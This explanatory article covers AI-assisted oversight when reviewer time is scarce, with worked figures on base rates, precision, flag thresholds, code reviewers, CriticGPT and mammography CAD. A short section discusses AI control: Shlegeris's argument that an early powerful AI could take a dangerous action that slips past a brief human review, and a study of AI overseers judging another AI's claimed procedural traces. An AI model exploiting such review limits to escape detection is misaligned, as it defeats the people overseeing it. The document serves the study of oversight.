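# Measuring AI-assisted oversight when human attention is limited

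## Why reviewer time limits oversight

AI-assisted oversight is the use of AI tools to help people check work they remain responsible for. The work may be a computer program, a medical image, a stream of online posts, or the actions of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself, with access to files, websites and other software). The tool flags places where something may be wrong, and a person reviews them and decides. AI safety researchers also speak of scalable or amplified oversight, usually with a more ambitious aim. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) uses "amplified oversight" for the problem of combining humans and AI to supervise systems that surpass human experts. In its experiments, run at Google DeepMind, people did the more ordinary task of checking facts in AI-written answers, and they were more accurate with an AI assistant.

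Code review is a common use of AI-assisted oversight because AI can now write code faster than people can review it (Murphy-Hill, 2026, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*). At OpenAI, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's software and comments where it detects a likely bug. It commented on 36% of the changes that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote entirely on its own (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). A developer then has to work out whether each reported bug is real.

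In Germany's breast screening programme, some radiologists use viewing software with a "safety net". The radiologist reads the mammogram first, and if they see nothing suspicious but the AI rates the images as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the region marked. The radiologist must then accept or reject the alert. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 260,739 women whose images at least one radiologist read with this software. The alert appeared for 2,233 of them. Radiologists accepted it 1,077 times, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

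Online posts are the largest case by volume. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses software to decide on posts that clearly break its rules or clearly do not, and sends uncertain ones to people. Software also ranks the posts awaiting human review by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. People could not review everything themselves. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the content produced on the two platforms at hundreds of billions of pieces a quarter. Reviewing each hundred billion pieces at ten seconds apiece would take about 278 million hours, which is a quarter's full-time work for more than half a million people.

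### Counting flags

A *flag* is a tool's signal that an item, or a place in it, may contain a problem. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 items, 20 of which have a serious problem. It flags 116 items, and 18 of those have a serious problem. The other 98 flags are *false flags*, raised on items with nothing seriously wrong.

| | Flag | No flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
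| No serious problem | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all items that contain a real problem, here 2%. *Recall* is the share of real problems caught. The tool alone catches 18 of 20, so its recall is 90%. (In breast screening, "recall" means calling a woman back for more tests, and the share of cancers caught is called *sensitivity*.) *Precision* is the share of flags that point to real problems, here 18 of 116, or about 16%. The *false positive rate* is the share of sound items that the tool flags, here 98 of 980, or 10%, which helps explain why precision is so much lower than recall.

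Accuracy, the share of all items that the tool classifies correctly, is of little use here. The tool classifies 900 of the 1,000 items correctly, an accuracy of 90%, but a tool that never raised a flag would reach 98% and catch nothing. Google's teaching material on machine learning also advises against using accuracy when one class of item is rare or one kind of mistake is more serious than the other.

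Of these figures, only the base rate is a fixed property of the items or of the tool. Many tools compute a score for each item and raise a flag when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold tends to reduce false flags but let more real problems through. A tool's *operating point* is the setting that determines how readily it raises a flag. This setting can be a numerical threshold, but Trębacz and colleagues adjust the same trade-off in their code reviewer with written instructions, which range from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. A statement that a tool "has 90% recall" therefore means little unless it also says how many false flags the tool raised at the same operating point.

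### Why most flags are false

The tool in the table makes the right call on 90% of the problem items and 90% of the sound ones. Yet more than five in six of its flags are false, because there are 49 sound items for every problem item. It flags 98 of the 980 sound items and 18 of the 20 problem items.

The general formula follows from the same counts. Write b for the base rate, r for the tool's recall and f for its false positive rate:

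precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

With b at 2%, r at 90% and f at 10%, precision is 0.018 / 0.116, the 16% from before. With the same tool, precision would be 90% if half the items had problems and 69% if 20% did. If only 0.2% did, precision would fall below 2%, and a reviewer would go through about 56 flags for each real problem.

Low base rates are normal in the settings where people most want help. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women in the German study. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, measured by views rather than posts. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, calculates precision (the share of alerts that are correct) at a prevalence of 1%, which it describes as plausible for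 a general stream of content. One detector would have a precision of 57%. An ensemble of several detectors would have a precision of 13%, because its false positive rate was more than nine times as high.

People tend to misjudge how likely a positive result is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) repeats the textbook example of a mammogram that detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Psychologists call the failure to account for the condition's rarity *base rate neglect*. A manager who buys a tool because of its high recall can make the same mistake.

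High precision at a low base rate is possible, but it requires a very low false positive rate. To reach 90% precision in the 1,000-item example without losing any recall, the tool would have to cut its false flags from 98 to 2. Meta reports that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook and about 92% on Instagram were correct. These figures cover only cases where Meta acted, and a company can hold back in doubtful cases. They don't measure how much violating content the same systems did not act on.

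### The review budget

A tool with low precision can still be worth having, depending on the *review budget*, which is the total human time available for checking a given body of work.

If a careful look at one item takes ten minutes, reading all 1,000 items would take 167 hours. A team with 20 hours can read 120 of them, and if it picks them at random, it can expect to come across two or three of the 20 problems. If it reads the 116 flagged items instead, it finishes in a little over 19 hours and has looked at 18 of the 20. The gain comes from the flags' precision, which is low at 16% but almost eight times the base rate.

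More than 16 of those 19 hours, however, go on false flags. With only ten hours, and no indication of which flags to open first, the team would get through 60 and expect to find about nine problems. The combined recall of the tool and the team would then be under half, although the tool's own recall is still 90%. Even reaching that level requires the reviewer to recognise every real problem on sight and spend no longer on a flagged item than on any other. The German screening data give some reason to doubt the assumption about time, since the median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net examinations, against 30 seconds for those that the AI had left unclassified. Flagged mammograms are probably harder to read anyway, so the alert itself may account for only part of the difference.

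In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each requires at the proper depth, and C is the reviewer time available. When V × L exceeds C, reviewers skip some outputs or read all of them less thoroughly. As evidence of less thorough reading, Naito cites patent offices, where promotion leaves examiners fewer hours for each application. Promoted examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

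In Naito's model, if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. A tool that doubles each reviewer's speed once and then stops improving gives the same delay. Naito assumes these growth rates and has not calibrated them against any institution, and the conclusion would not hold for a tool that kept improving as fast as the load grew. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes a similar comparison for companies that hand their research to AI. It defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. It counts human labour as part of the capacity to close the gap, but adds that a company may leave capacity unused if it decides that oversight takes too much time or money.

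### Oversight as a matter of quantity

In a short essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris (2024) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made reviewer time central to the theory of oversight. Shlegeris writes that discussions of scalable oversight mostly imagine a very powerful AI whose actions have subtle properties that people cannot understand. He accepts that such cases matter but thinks another kind is more central, in which people could understand any one of the AI's actions given enough time, but the AI takes too many for them to spend that long on each.

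Understanding an action here means being able to tell how good it was, even without knowing what the best action would have been. For example, to judge an AI agent's bug fix, a reviewer has to learn the relevant code, read the tests the agent added and find out what the change was supposed to do. This might take an afternoon, and at that rate a thousand fixes would take a thousand afternoons.

On this view, an oversight tool should be judged by how much it improves the quality of oversight per hour of human time. Developers should plan around the time available to review each action, because it determines how subtle a flaw reviewers can catch. That time can change. If powerful models turn out to learn more from each human judgement during training, developers may do best to collect far fewer judgements and spend much more time on each. Speed also matters, separately from total labour, because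 an agent may sit idle while it waits for approval, and some kinds of training work less well when judgements arrive late.

Shlegeris treats limited reviewer time as the central case because he forecasts that much of the danger from AI will come from early transformative systems that are not very much smarter than people. Such a system could plausibly do something dangerous that escapes detection in the ten minutes of review an action normally gets, but it is unlikely to do something that would escape an investigation using the entire budget of the project that built it. The argument will be less persuasive to someone who expects AI to move quickly beyond human comprehension.

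It also has a limit, which Shlegeris states. Some actions may be so subtle that checking just one would take more resources than the whole project has, so in practice they can't be checked.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a simple model in which a person who checks a flawed piece of work for V minutes finds the flaw with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find a flaw of that kind. If κ is five minutes, a ten-minute check succeeds 86% of the time. If κ is 500 hours, the same check succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and a tool that doubled the reviewer's speed would raise that to twice in 3,000. For a reviewer with ten minutes, a flaw that takes 500 hours to find is almost the same as one that can never be found. Modest time savings therefore help a great deal with ordinary flaws but hardly at all with very subtle ones. Real searches need not follow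 this curve, but any curve that starts near zero and rises slowly has the same consequence.

### Fixing the time or fixing the quality

If a tool's value is the amount of oversight it provides per hour of reviewer time, an evaluator can measure it in two ways. The first is to fix the time and compare quality. Reviewers get the same number of hours with and without the tool, or with each of two tools, on the same 1,000 items, and the evaluator counts the problems they catch. This suits an organisation whose staff will not grow. The second is to set a quality standard and measure how much human work each tool needs to reach it. A hospital or a bank with a standard to meet is more likely to want this measurement.

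In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how much clinician review AI systems need to reach a set reliability. Sixteen systems audited patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and a rule decided which audits to pass to a clinician. By themselves, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, getting 72.8% and 72.5% of cases right. But for the combined system of AI and clinician to reach 76% reliability, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Two systems can make the same number of mistakes but differ in how well the rule picks those mistakes out for review. The comparison counts cases rather than minutes, so it would mislead if one system's doubtful cases took clinicians much longer to settle.

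Outside a designed test, time and quality usually change together, so a saving in time is easy to misread. Lijo imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a brief that would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks the draft against its sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other accepts the draft because it looks good and finishes in six. The second analyst is much faster but leaves both wrong figures in the brief. Each is an *escaped problem*, a real problem still present after review has ended.

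Lijo proposes reporting the minutes saved together with the change in escaped defects, and calculating the repair time per defect at which the two balance. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more defects per hundred tasks, the break-even repair time is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes per defect. The tool saves time overall if an escaped defect takes less than ten hours to fix later, and loses time if it takes more. To measure the change in defects, someone has to audit finished work from both conditions without knowing which is which. Where serious defects are rare, the audit must cover a great many items to detect a difference.

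## How many flags a tool should raise

Whoever deploys a flagging tool has to choose how readily it raises flags, and catching more problems usually means more false flags for people to read. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) measured this trade-off on code changes with 1,505 reference comments. The paper's own AI reviewer reproduced 12–20% of those comments, depending on its configuration, and 25–38% of the comments it wrote matched a reference comment. Two versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reproduced 23–29%, but only 7–8% of their comments matched. A developer would read three or four comments per match from the paper's reviewer and 12 to 14 from Claude Code. An unmatched comment can still be correct, so the true precision of both tools is probably higher. Whether the extra matches are worth the extra reading depends on how much catching a problem saves and how much time a false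 flag wastes.

### When a flag is worth showing

A tool should show a flag if the expected benefit exceeds the cost of checking it plus the expected harm of a false alarm. In their account of OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a reported bug as:

P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the bug is real, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is not. C_saved is the cost the developer avoids by learning of a real bug now. C_human verification is the cost of checking the report, which the developer incurs whether or not the bug is real. C_false alarm is any further damage from a wrong report, such as a needless change to working code.

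Suppose that catching a real bug saves 120 minutes of later work, checking a report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm costs another five. (These times are invented, and an organisation would have to measure its own.) A report with a 16% chance of being right is worth 0.16 × 120 − 10 − 0.84 × 5, or about five minutes. With a 10% chance, it loses 2.5 minutes. Setting the formula to zero gives the break-even probability:

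(C_human verification + C_false alarm) / (C_saved + C_false alarm)

Here that is 15 / 125, or 12%.

This test applies to each flag, so some flags can fail it even when the tool's average precision is high enough to pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 items with 20 problems, suppose the tool also has a stricter and a more lenient setting.

| Setting | Real problems flagged | False flags | Precision | Checking time | Net saving at 2 hours per problem | Net saving at 20 hours per problem |
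|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 40 | 29% | 9.3 hours | 19.3 hours | 307 hours |
| Original | 18 | 98 | 16% | 19.3 hours | 8.5 hours | 333 hours |
| Lenient | 19 | 158 | 11% | 29.5 hours | −4.7 hours | 337 hours |

If each problem wastes two hours, the original setting saves time because its average precision of 16% is above the 12% break-even point. The strict setting still saves more than twice as much, because the 60 flags it drops contain only two real problems, a precision of about 3%.

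The strict setting also suits a team that is short of time. In ten hours the team can open every flag and see 16 real problems, compared with about nine on the original setting. If the team recognises every real problem it sees, the combined recall of tool and team rises to 80%, even though the tool's own recall has fallen. When a team is this busy, spending ten minutes on a flag means giving up whatever else it would have found in that time, which may be worth much more than ten minutes' wages.

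Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, arrives at the same condition from the other direction, by asking how strong the evidence must be before an alarm should sound. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard rule. The measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if there were a problem than if there were not. With b as the base rate, the alarm should sound when this ratio exceeds:

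((1 − b) / b) × (net cost of a false alarm / net cost of a miss)

In the example, a false alarm wastes 15 minutes. A miss loses 110 minutes, because catching the problem would have saved 120 and checking the flag would have taken 10. At a base rate of 2%, the threshold is 49 × 15 / 110, or about 6.7. At a base rate of 20%, it is about 0.5. A tool therefore needs stronger evidence to flag a rarer problem.

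### Alarms watched by busy people

These formulas assume that the person checks every flag equally well. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, studied the case where how well the person checks depends on the alarm. Their examples were automated factories, airliner cockpits and power-plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor raises an alarm and a human operator examines the data to confirm or reject the alarm. They modelled the operator and the monitor as two detectors with noisy, partly overlapping views of the same process.

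Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this setting is not the best for the alarm and operator together, whose combined performance depends heavily on how the threshold interacts with the way the operator monitors. They concluded that designers could improve performance substantially by considering the operator's workload when they choose the threshold.

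An alarm can direct a human operator's attention and leave the final decision to the operator, who can reject false alarms. A low threshold can still hurt performance, because each alarm takes the operator away from other work. An operator who has met many false alarms may also respond late to new ones or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) summarises an earlier result that an operator with an alarm may outperform an operator alone only when the alarm's false alarm rate is relatively low.

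Even without the workload problem, pairing a person with an alarm can bring only small gains. Meyer and Kuchar measure a detector's ability by d′, the distance between its typical readings for signal and for noise, in standard deviations. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can together reach about 1.3. If the alarm's d′ is 0.5, the pair reaches 1.08. If it is 2, the pair reaches 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. These are upper limits, because they assume that the person's and the alarm's evidence is independent and that the person gives the alarm exactly the right weight. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people gave good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much, so a pair can do worse than its better member alone.

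In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to training. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise solves the task unaided, which takes effort. Extra accuracy on cases the person will redo anyway does not help the team, so they trained models to maximise the team's expected payoff instead. On a dataset they constructed, training a simple model this way raised the team's actual payoff from 0.593 to 0.654, although the model was less accurate. On hospital mortality data, the payoff fell from 0.80 to 0.765. The argument against choosing a tool by its solo accuracy stands, but this training method did not reliably improve the team's results.

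### CriticGPT

OpenAI faced this problem in 2024, when it trained a model called CriticGPT to find faults in code written by ChatGPT. OpenAI wanted it to help the contractors whose ratings of ChatGPT's answers are used in training. To get code with known faults, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and explain each one as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated critiques of the altered code. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT and a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique.

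The more claims a critique made, the likelier it was to catch the planted bug, and the likelier it was to include a trivial complaint or a bug that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues wanted to control this balance without retraining the critic each time, and developed a procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. The software makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, which commits it to finding something to criticise there. The critic writes four versions, and the software keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic quote and criticise another passage in each, and repeats the process for four rounds. From the 28 critiques produced along the way, it picks the one with the highest value of:

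reward score + length modifier × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.7 and quotes five. The short critique ranks higher with a length modifier of 0.05, by 1.10 to 0.95, but the long one ranks higher with a modifier of 0.2, by 1.7 to 1.4. A higher modifier therefore gives a more comprehensive critique but also more spurious claims. The four values the researchers tried produced critiques with an average of two, three, four and five quoted passages.

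Contractors also wrote critiques by editing drafts from CriticGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, and writing a critique took them around 50 minutes. Contractors who started from a draft wrote much more comprehensive critiques than those working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer spurious claims, and no setting of the model alone achieved as good a combination. Contractors often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own, so much of their contribution was filtering out false flags.

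That result suggests that a tool can run at a more lenient setting when a careful person will filter its output, but 50 minutes per answer is a long time. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know which balance of bugs and spurious claims would best help the people rating ChatGPT. To find out, they would have had to collect separate ratings and train a separate model at each setting, which was too expensive.

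### Precision first

For the code reviewer that OpenAI later deployed, Trębacz and colleagues chose to accept somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, so that developers would trust its comments. They reasoned that safeguards often fail because they are impractical, and that people will bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. They also warn that a correct comment can have negative value if it concerns something trivial, such as a typo in a personal research notebook.

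By October 2025 the reviewer was checking more than 100,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. Amazon researchers call this kind of percentage a *fix rate*. According to their paper, *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, companies use it because nobody knows where all the real faults in industrial code are, which makes it infeasible to measure precision and recall. A low fix rate is good evidence that a tool's comments are wrong or that developers cannot act on them.

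The 52.7% fix rate may differ from the reviewer's precision, because a developer can follow a wrong comment or ignore a right one. In a talk, Trębacz described several times when she at first thought a comment on her code was wrong and found only after an hour's investigation that it was right. The fix rate also doesn't account for bugs the reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes have needed bug fixes later, which is better evidence about missed bugs, but they give no figures.

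Google had already built developers' reactions into its definition of a false alarm. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018) describes the company's tools for static analysis, which look for faults in code without running it. Google counts a warning as an *effective false positive* if the developer took no positive action after seeing it. This includes correct warnings that developers misunderstand, but excludes mistaken warnings that prompt them to tidy the code usefully. Developers complained about once a week that one Google check had miscounted. The check was right every time, and the complaints stopped when the team reworded the message.

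Google set different limits on effective false positives for different kinds of checks. Checks that stopped a program from compiling could not produce any. For warnings shown during code review, the rate had to stay below 10%, and the team switched off a check when developers clicked "Not useful" too often. This fits the formula, because a false alarm that halts someone's work does more harm than one they can read and dismiss.

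If every comment from OpenAI's reviewer that led to no code change were an effective false positive, the rate would be 47.3%, nearly five times Google's limit. The comparison is rough, since a developer may respond to a comment in other ways or plan to deal with it later. Google's checks were also mostly simple, while OpenAI's reviewer looks for faults that depend on how parts of a program interact. A developer might reasonably accept more false alarms to catch those faults.

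OpenAI sets its checkers differently when it trains a model to write code. Automated checks score the model's attempts, and Trębacz and colleagues let these checks be over-sensitive so that they catch as many mistakes as possible. No developer has to read each verdict, so verification takes almost no human time. In the earlier example, removing the ten minutes of checking would lower the break-even probability from 12% to 4%. A training-time check can also use extra information about the task, while a deployed reviewer often has to infer the developer's intent. Trębacz and colleagues advise against using the same checker for training and deployment. A model trained with an over-sensitive checker may start to write overly cautious or stylised code, and the same checker would annoy developers.

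### What the last few misses cost

Once a tool misses very little, removing the remaining misses can involve a large tradeoff. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five AI models as overseers of another AI's work. The overseers had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations that either met all of a user's criteria or broke exactly one, and they could always see the evidence of any breach. Some recommendations came with a *procedural trace*, an account of the steps the recommending AI claimed to have taken. The researchers wanted to know whether a detailed trace, in which the AI claimed to have checked every criterion, would make the overseers more gullible.

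It made them more suspicious. Without a trace, the overseers missed 1.4% of the bad recommendations and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. With a detailed trace they missed none, but they wrongly rejected 60% of the good ones. In a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, that means:

| | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if both cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trace | 7 | 195 | 202 |
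| Detailed trace | 0 | 300 | 300 |

The detailed trace prevents seven misses and causes 105 extra false alarms. It is worth having only if a miss does more than 15 times (105 / 7) as much harm as a false alarm.

The ratio of 15 depends on half of the recommendations being bad. At a base rate of 2%, the same error rates would mean about 0.28 fewer misses and 206 more false alarms per 1,000 items, so a miss would have to be about 735 times as bad as a false alarm to offset them. The ratio is also imprecise, because a miss rate of 1.4% is only about four of 285 judgements. With two misses the ratio would have been 30, and with eight it would have been 7.5.

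The average also hides large differences between models. When overseers went from seeing no trace to seeing the most elaborate one, Qwen3-Next's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 22% to 30%. The false alarms arose partly because the overseers could not tell which restaurant each piece of evidence described. Labelling the evidence cut Qwen3-Next's rate from 96% to 65%.

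*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) tested how well GPT-4o could judge whether short programs met their requirements. Asking it to explain its verdicts reduced the number of faulty programs it accepted from 19 to none, but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. On that benchmark, asking for an explanation is worthwhile only if accepting a faulty program is at least about 14 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

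Current models vary widely in how they trade missed faults against false rejections. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of circuit designs, with one correct and one faulty design in each pair. Together the models rejected correct designs 325 times and missed faulty ones 59 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed no faults but rejected 13.2% of the correct designs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5% of the faults and rejected 1.8% of the correct designs. If half the designs are faulty, Gemini is the better choice once a miss is about 3.3 times as harmful as a false rejection. If 2% are faulty, a miss would have to be about 160 times as harmful.

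### Fewer false flags at the same recall

A tool can sometimes gain precision without losing recall. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model that could access the whole code repository and run code caught more critical bugs and raised fewer false alarms. Mahmud improved several weaker models by having them write their reasoning before their verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%, mainly because it rejected fewer correct designs.

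Giving a review tool local knowledge also helps. In *Custom Code Review rules for Codex*, Srikanth (2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer found 98% of expected violations when developers had written down the rules for their own code, compared with 58.3% without those rules. Broad instructions easily produced noise, so he recommends short rules that apply to one part of the code and describe a safe alternative.

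Using a second AI to filter the first one's flags has had more mixed results. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best method was 93–94% accurate at sorting real warnings from false ones in industrial code, but its recall was below the 90% that companies expect, so some manual review was still necessary. Comments written by an AI reviewer may be harder to sort, because a wrong one can sound plausible. In *CRJudgeBench* (2026), the best existing model identified only 21% of untrustworthy review comments and the paper's own system identified 38%, so using either as a filter would leave most of them for people to deal with.

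### When many false flags are worth it

Putting precision first makes sense when most of the problems are modest, but it makes less sense for a serious security hole. If a false alarm takes 15 minutes to check, even the ratio of 735 equals about 184 hours of work, and a break-in or a long outage can easily cost more than that much labor.

In the example with 1,000 items, the lenient setting is the worst of the three if an escaped problem takes two hours to deal with, and the best if it takes 20. Compared with the original setting, it raises 61 more flags and catches one more real problem, which is worthwhile once an escaped problem takes about 15 hours. If one takes 1,000 hours, reviewers could check about 4,000 false flags for each real one and still save time.

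Those 4,000 checks would take 667 hours, though, and the calculated benefit depends on the reviewer examining the last flag as carefully as the first. An organisation that lacks the time, or whose reviewers have stopped paying attention, will not get that benefit. It is often better to set a lower threshold for more serious problems, so that a faint sign of a security hole produces a flag but a faint sign of poor style does not. OpenAI's reviewer allows some of this, since developers can give it different instructions for different parts of their code.

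Organisations may also lean too far towards precision, because developers see every false flag and can complain about it, but may not learn about a missed problem for months, if at all. A team that adjusts its tool according to clicks, reactions and fix rates therefore learns mostly about false flags.

Wickens and Colcombe found experimental support for tolerating more false alarms. Student pilots kept a cursor on a target, to simulate flying, while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. They were helped by an automatic alert that was right about 75% of the time in both experiments. Per 80 aircraft, it made ten misses and ten false alarms in the first experiment, and four misses and 16 false alarms in the second. The pilots were less inclined to comply with the second alert, but they identified conflicts more accurately and steered better, probably because they could rely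 on it to sound when there was a conflict. But more than half of the aircraft were on a collision course, so even the second alert was right 72% of the times it sounded. If only 2% had been on a collision course, an alert with the same detection and false alarm rates would have been right less than 4% of the times it sounded.

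## The time it takes to dismiss a false flag

*Dismissal time* is the time a reviewer needs to examine a false flag and reject it. The examples so far assumed that checking a flag takes ten minutes, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic, but researchers have measured dismissal time in breast imaging. In 1998, US regulators approved software that marks suspicious places on mammograms (X-rays of the breast), and several teams have since timed radiologists reviewing the marks. Dismissal times in these studies range from a few seconds to more than two minutes.

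### Why nearly all the marks are false

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is pattern-recognition software that marks features associated with breast cancer on an image, mainly masses and tiny specks of calcium. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* (Nover, Jagtap and colleagues, 2009), the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to interpret a digital mammogram before they see the marks, and they must not drop a finding of their own because CAD left it unmarked. Radiologists who follow these rules therefore check the marks in addition to doing all their usual work.

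Nover and colleagues also summarise an early study by Freer and Ulissey, in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the marks. Even so, the radiologists found 19.5% more cancers with CAD, and the share of women they called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%.

As with other flags, most CAD marks are false mainly because the base rate is low, but CAD also tends to mark several places on each mammogram. *Interpretation time for screening mammography* (Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues, 2020) reports an average of 2.8 marks per mammogram in a US sample. At that rate, 1,000 mammograms carry 2,800 marks, while only about five of the 1,000 women have cancer. A standard mammogram has two views of each breast, so even if CAD marked every cancer in both views, about 2,790 of the marks would be false.

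### Timing the marks

*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) covers two studies that timed readers with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). Khoo and colleagues found that readers in the British screening programme, who were still working with film, took 25 seconds per case without CAD and 45 seconds with it. Tchou and colleagues timed five US radiologists on 267 digital cases. An observer recorded how long each reading took without CAD, and then how much longer the radiologist needed to take account of the CAD marks. The review reports that CAD added 23 seconds on average, or 19%.

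The two results are nearly the same in seconds but very different as percentages (80% and 19%), because the British readers were much faster to begin with. A percentage increase in reading time at one clinic is therefore hard to apply to another.

Tchou's team also estimated that a mark on a possible mass added 7.3 seconds and a mark on calcium specks added 3.2. But Schwartz and colleagues point out that radiologists may behave differently with an observer beside them, and that the study added a step to their normal work.

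Schwartz and colleagues avoided both problems by using old records. They expected marks to make no difference, because they had the impression that radiologists disregard marks when there are many. They took 1,832 mammograms that ten radiologists had read between 2011 and 2014, and counted the time between one signed report and the next as the reading time for the second. They used only weekend sessions, from Friday afternoon onwards, when radiologists work alone and can go home once they finish, and left out each radiologist's first report of the day and any unusually long gaps, which were probably interruptions.

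Their statistical model multiplies a radiologist's usual reading time by a fixed factor for each mark:

reading time = baseline × 1.0435^(number of marks)

The baseline reading time also depends on the number of images, the density of the breast and the radiologist's conclusion. Each extra mark adds 4.35% to the reading time, so a reading that would take 120 seconds with no marks takes about 125 seconds with one mark and 135 with the average of 2.8. The model estimates that the increase per mark is between 1.7% and 7.0% for 95% of radiologists.

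Schwartz and colleagues tested whether each further mark added less time than the one before, as it would if radiologists ignored marks once there were many. They found no significant sign of this. Few of the mammograms had a large number of marks, so the result is more secure for three marks than for 17, the highest count in the sample.

Gaps between reports can include short phone calls, and they don't show what the radiologist was looking at. CAD had processed every mammogram in the sample, so the baseline includes the time needed to open and glance over its display. The model also adjusts for whether the radiologist called the woman back. Readings that led to a call-back took 21% longer than those with a harmless finding. If a false mark prompted the call-back, the model may attribute some of the time the mark added to the decision to call her back.

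Even so, the two methods agree well. The average mammogram in the sample had about 1.4 marks of each kind, which would add 14 or 15 seconds of reading time by Tchou's figures. The formula gives 15 extra seconds for a two-minute reading. Both come to roughly five seconds per mark.

Marks can also save time if radiologists see them from the start. Masud and colleagues summarise a study of tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces many images of each breast. Twenty radiologists read 240 cases 29.2% faster when CAD was available during the reading, with no loss of accuracy. The marks probably helped them decide where to look among so many images.

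### Seconds spent for no extra cancers

Larger US comparisons did not reproduce the increase in detected cancers that Freer and Ulissey reported, which would easily have justified spending a few seconds on each mark. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists read 495,818 digital mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it. Their sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. They correctly cleared 91.6% of the women without cancer when they used CAD and 91.4% when they did not, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it.

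Results from the earlier film era were no better. At seven facilities that introduced CAD between 1998 and 2002, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by about 20%, but the number of cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. ecancer's *Computer aided detection does not improve mammogram accuracy* reports that Joshua Fenton and colleagues later analysed more than 1.6 million film mammograms and again found no gain in accuracy.

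None of these comparisons assigned CAD at random, so differences between clinics or patients may have hidden a small benefit. Some evidence does favour CAD. Masud and colleagues cite a study of 163,099 women on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, in which CAD use was associated with earlier diagnosis of invasive cancers. It was also associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of breast cancer that has not spread into surrounding tissue and often grows slowly, but not with more diagnoses of invasive cancer overall.

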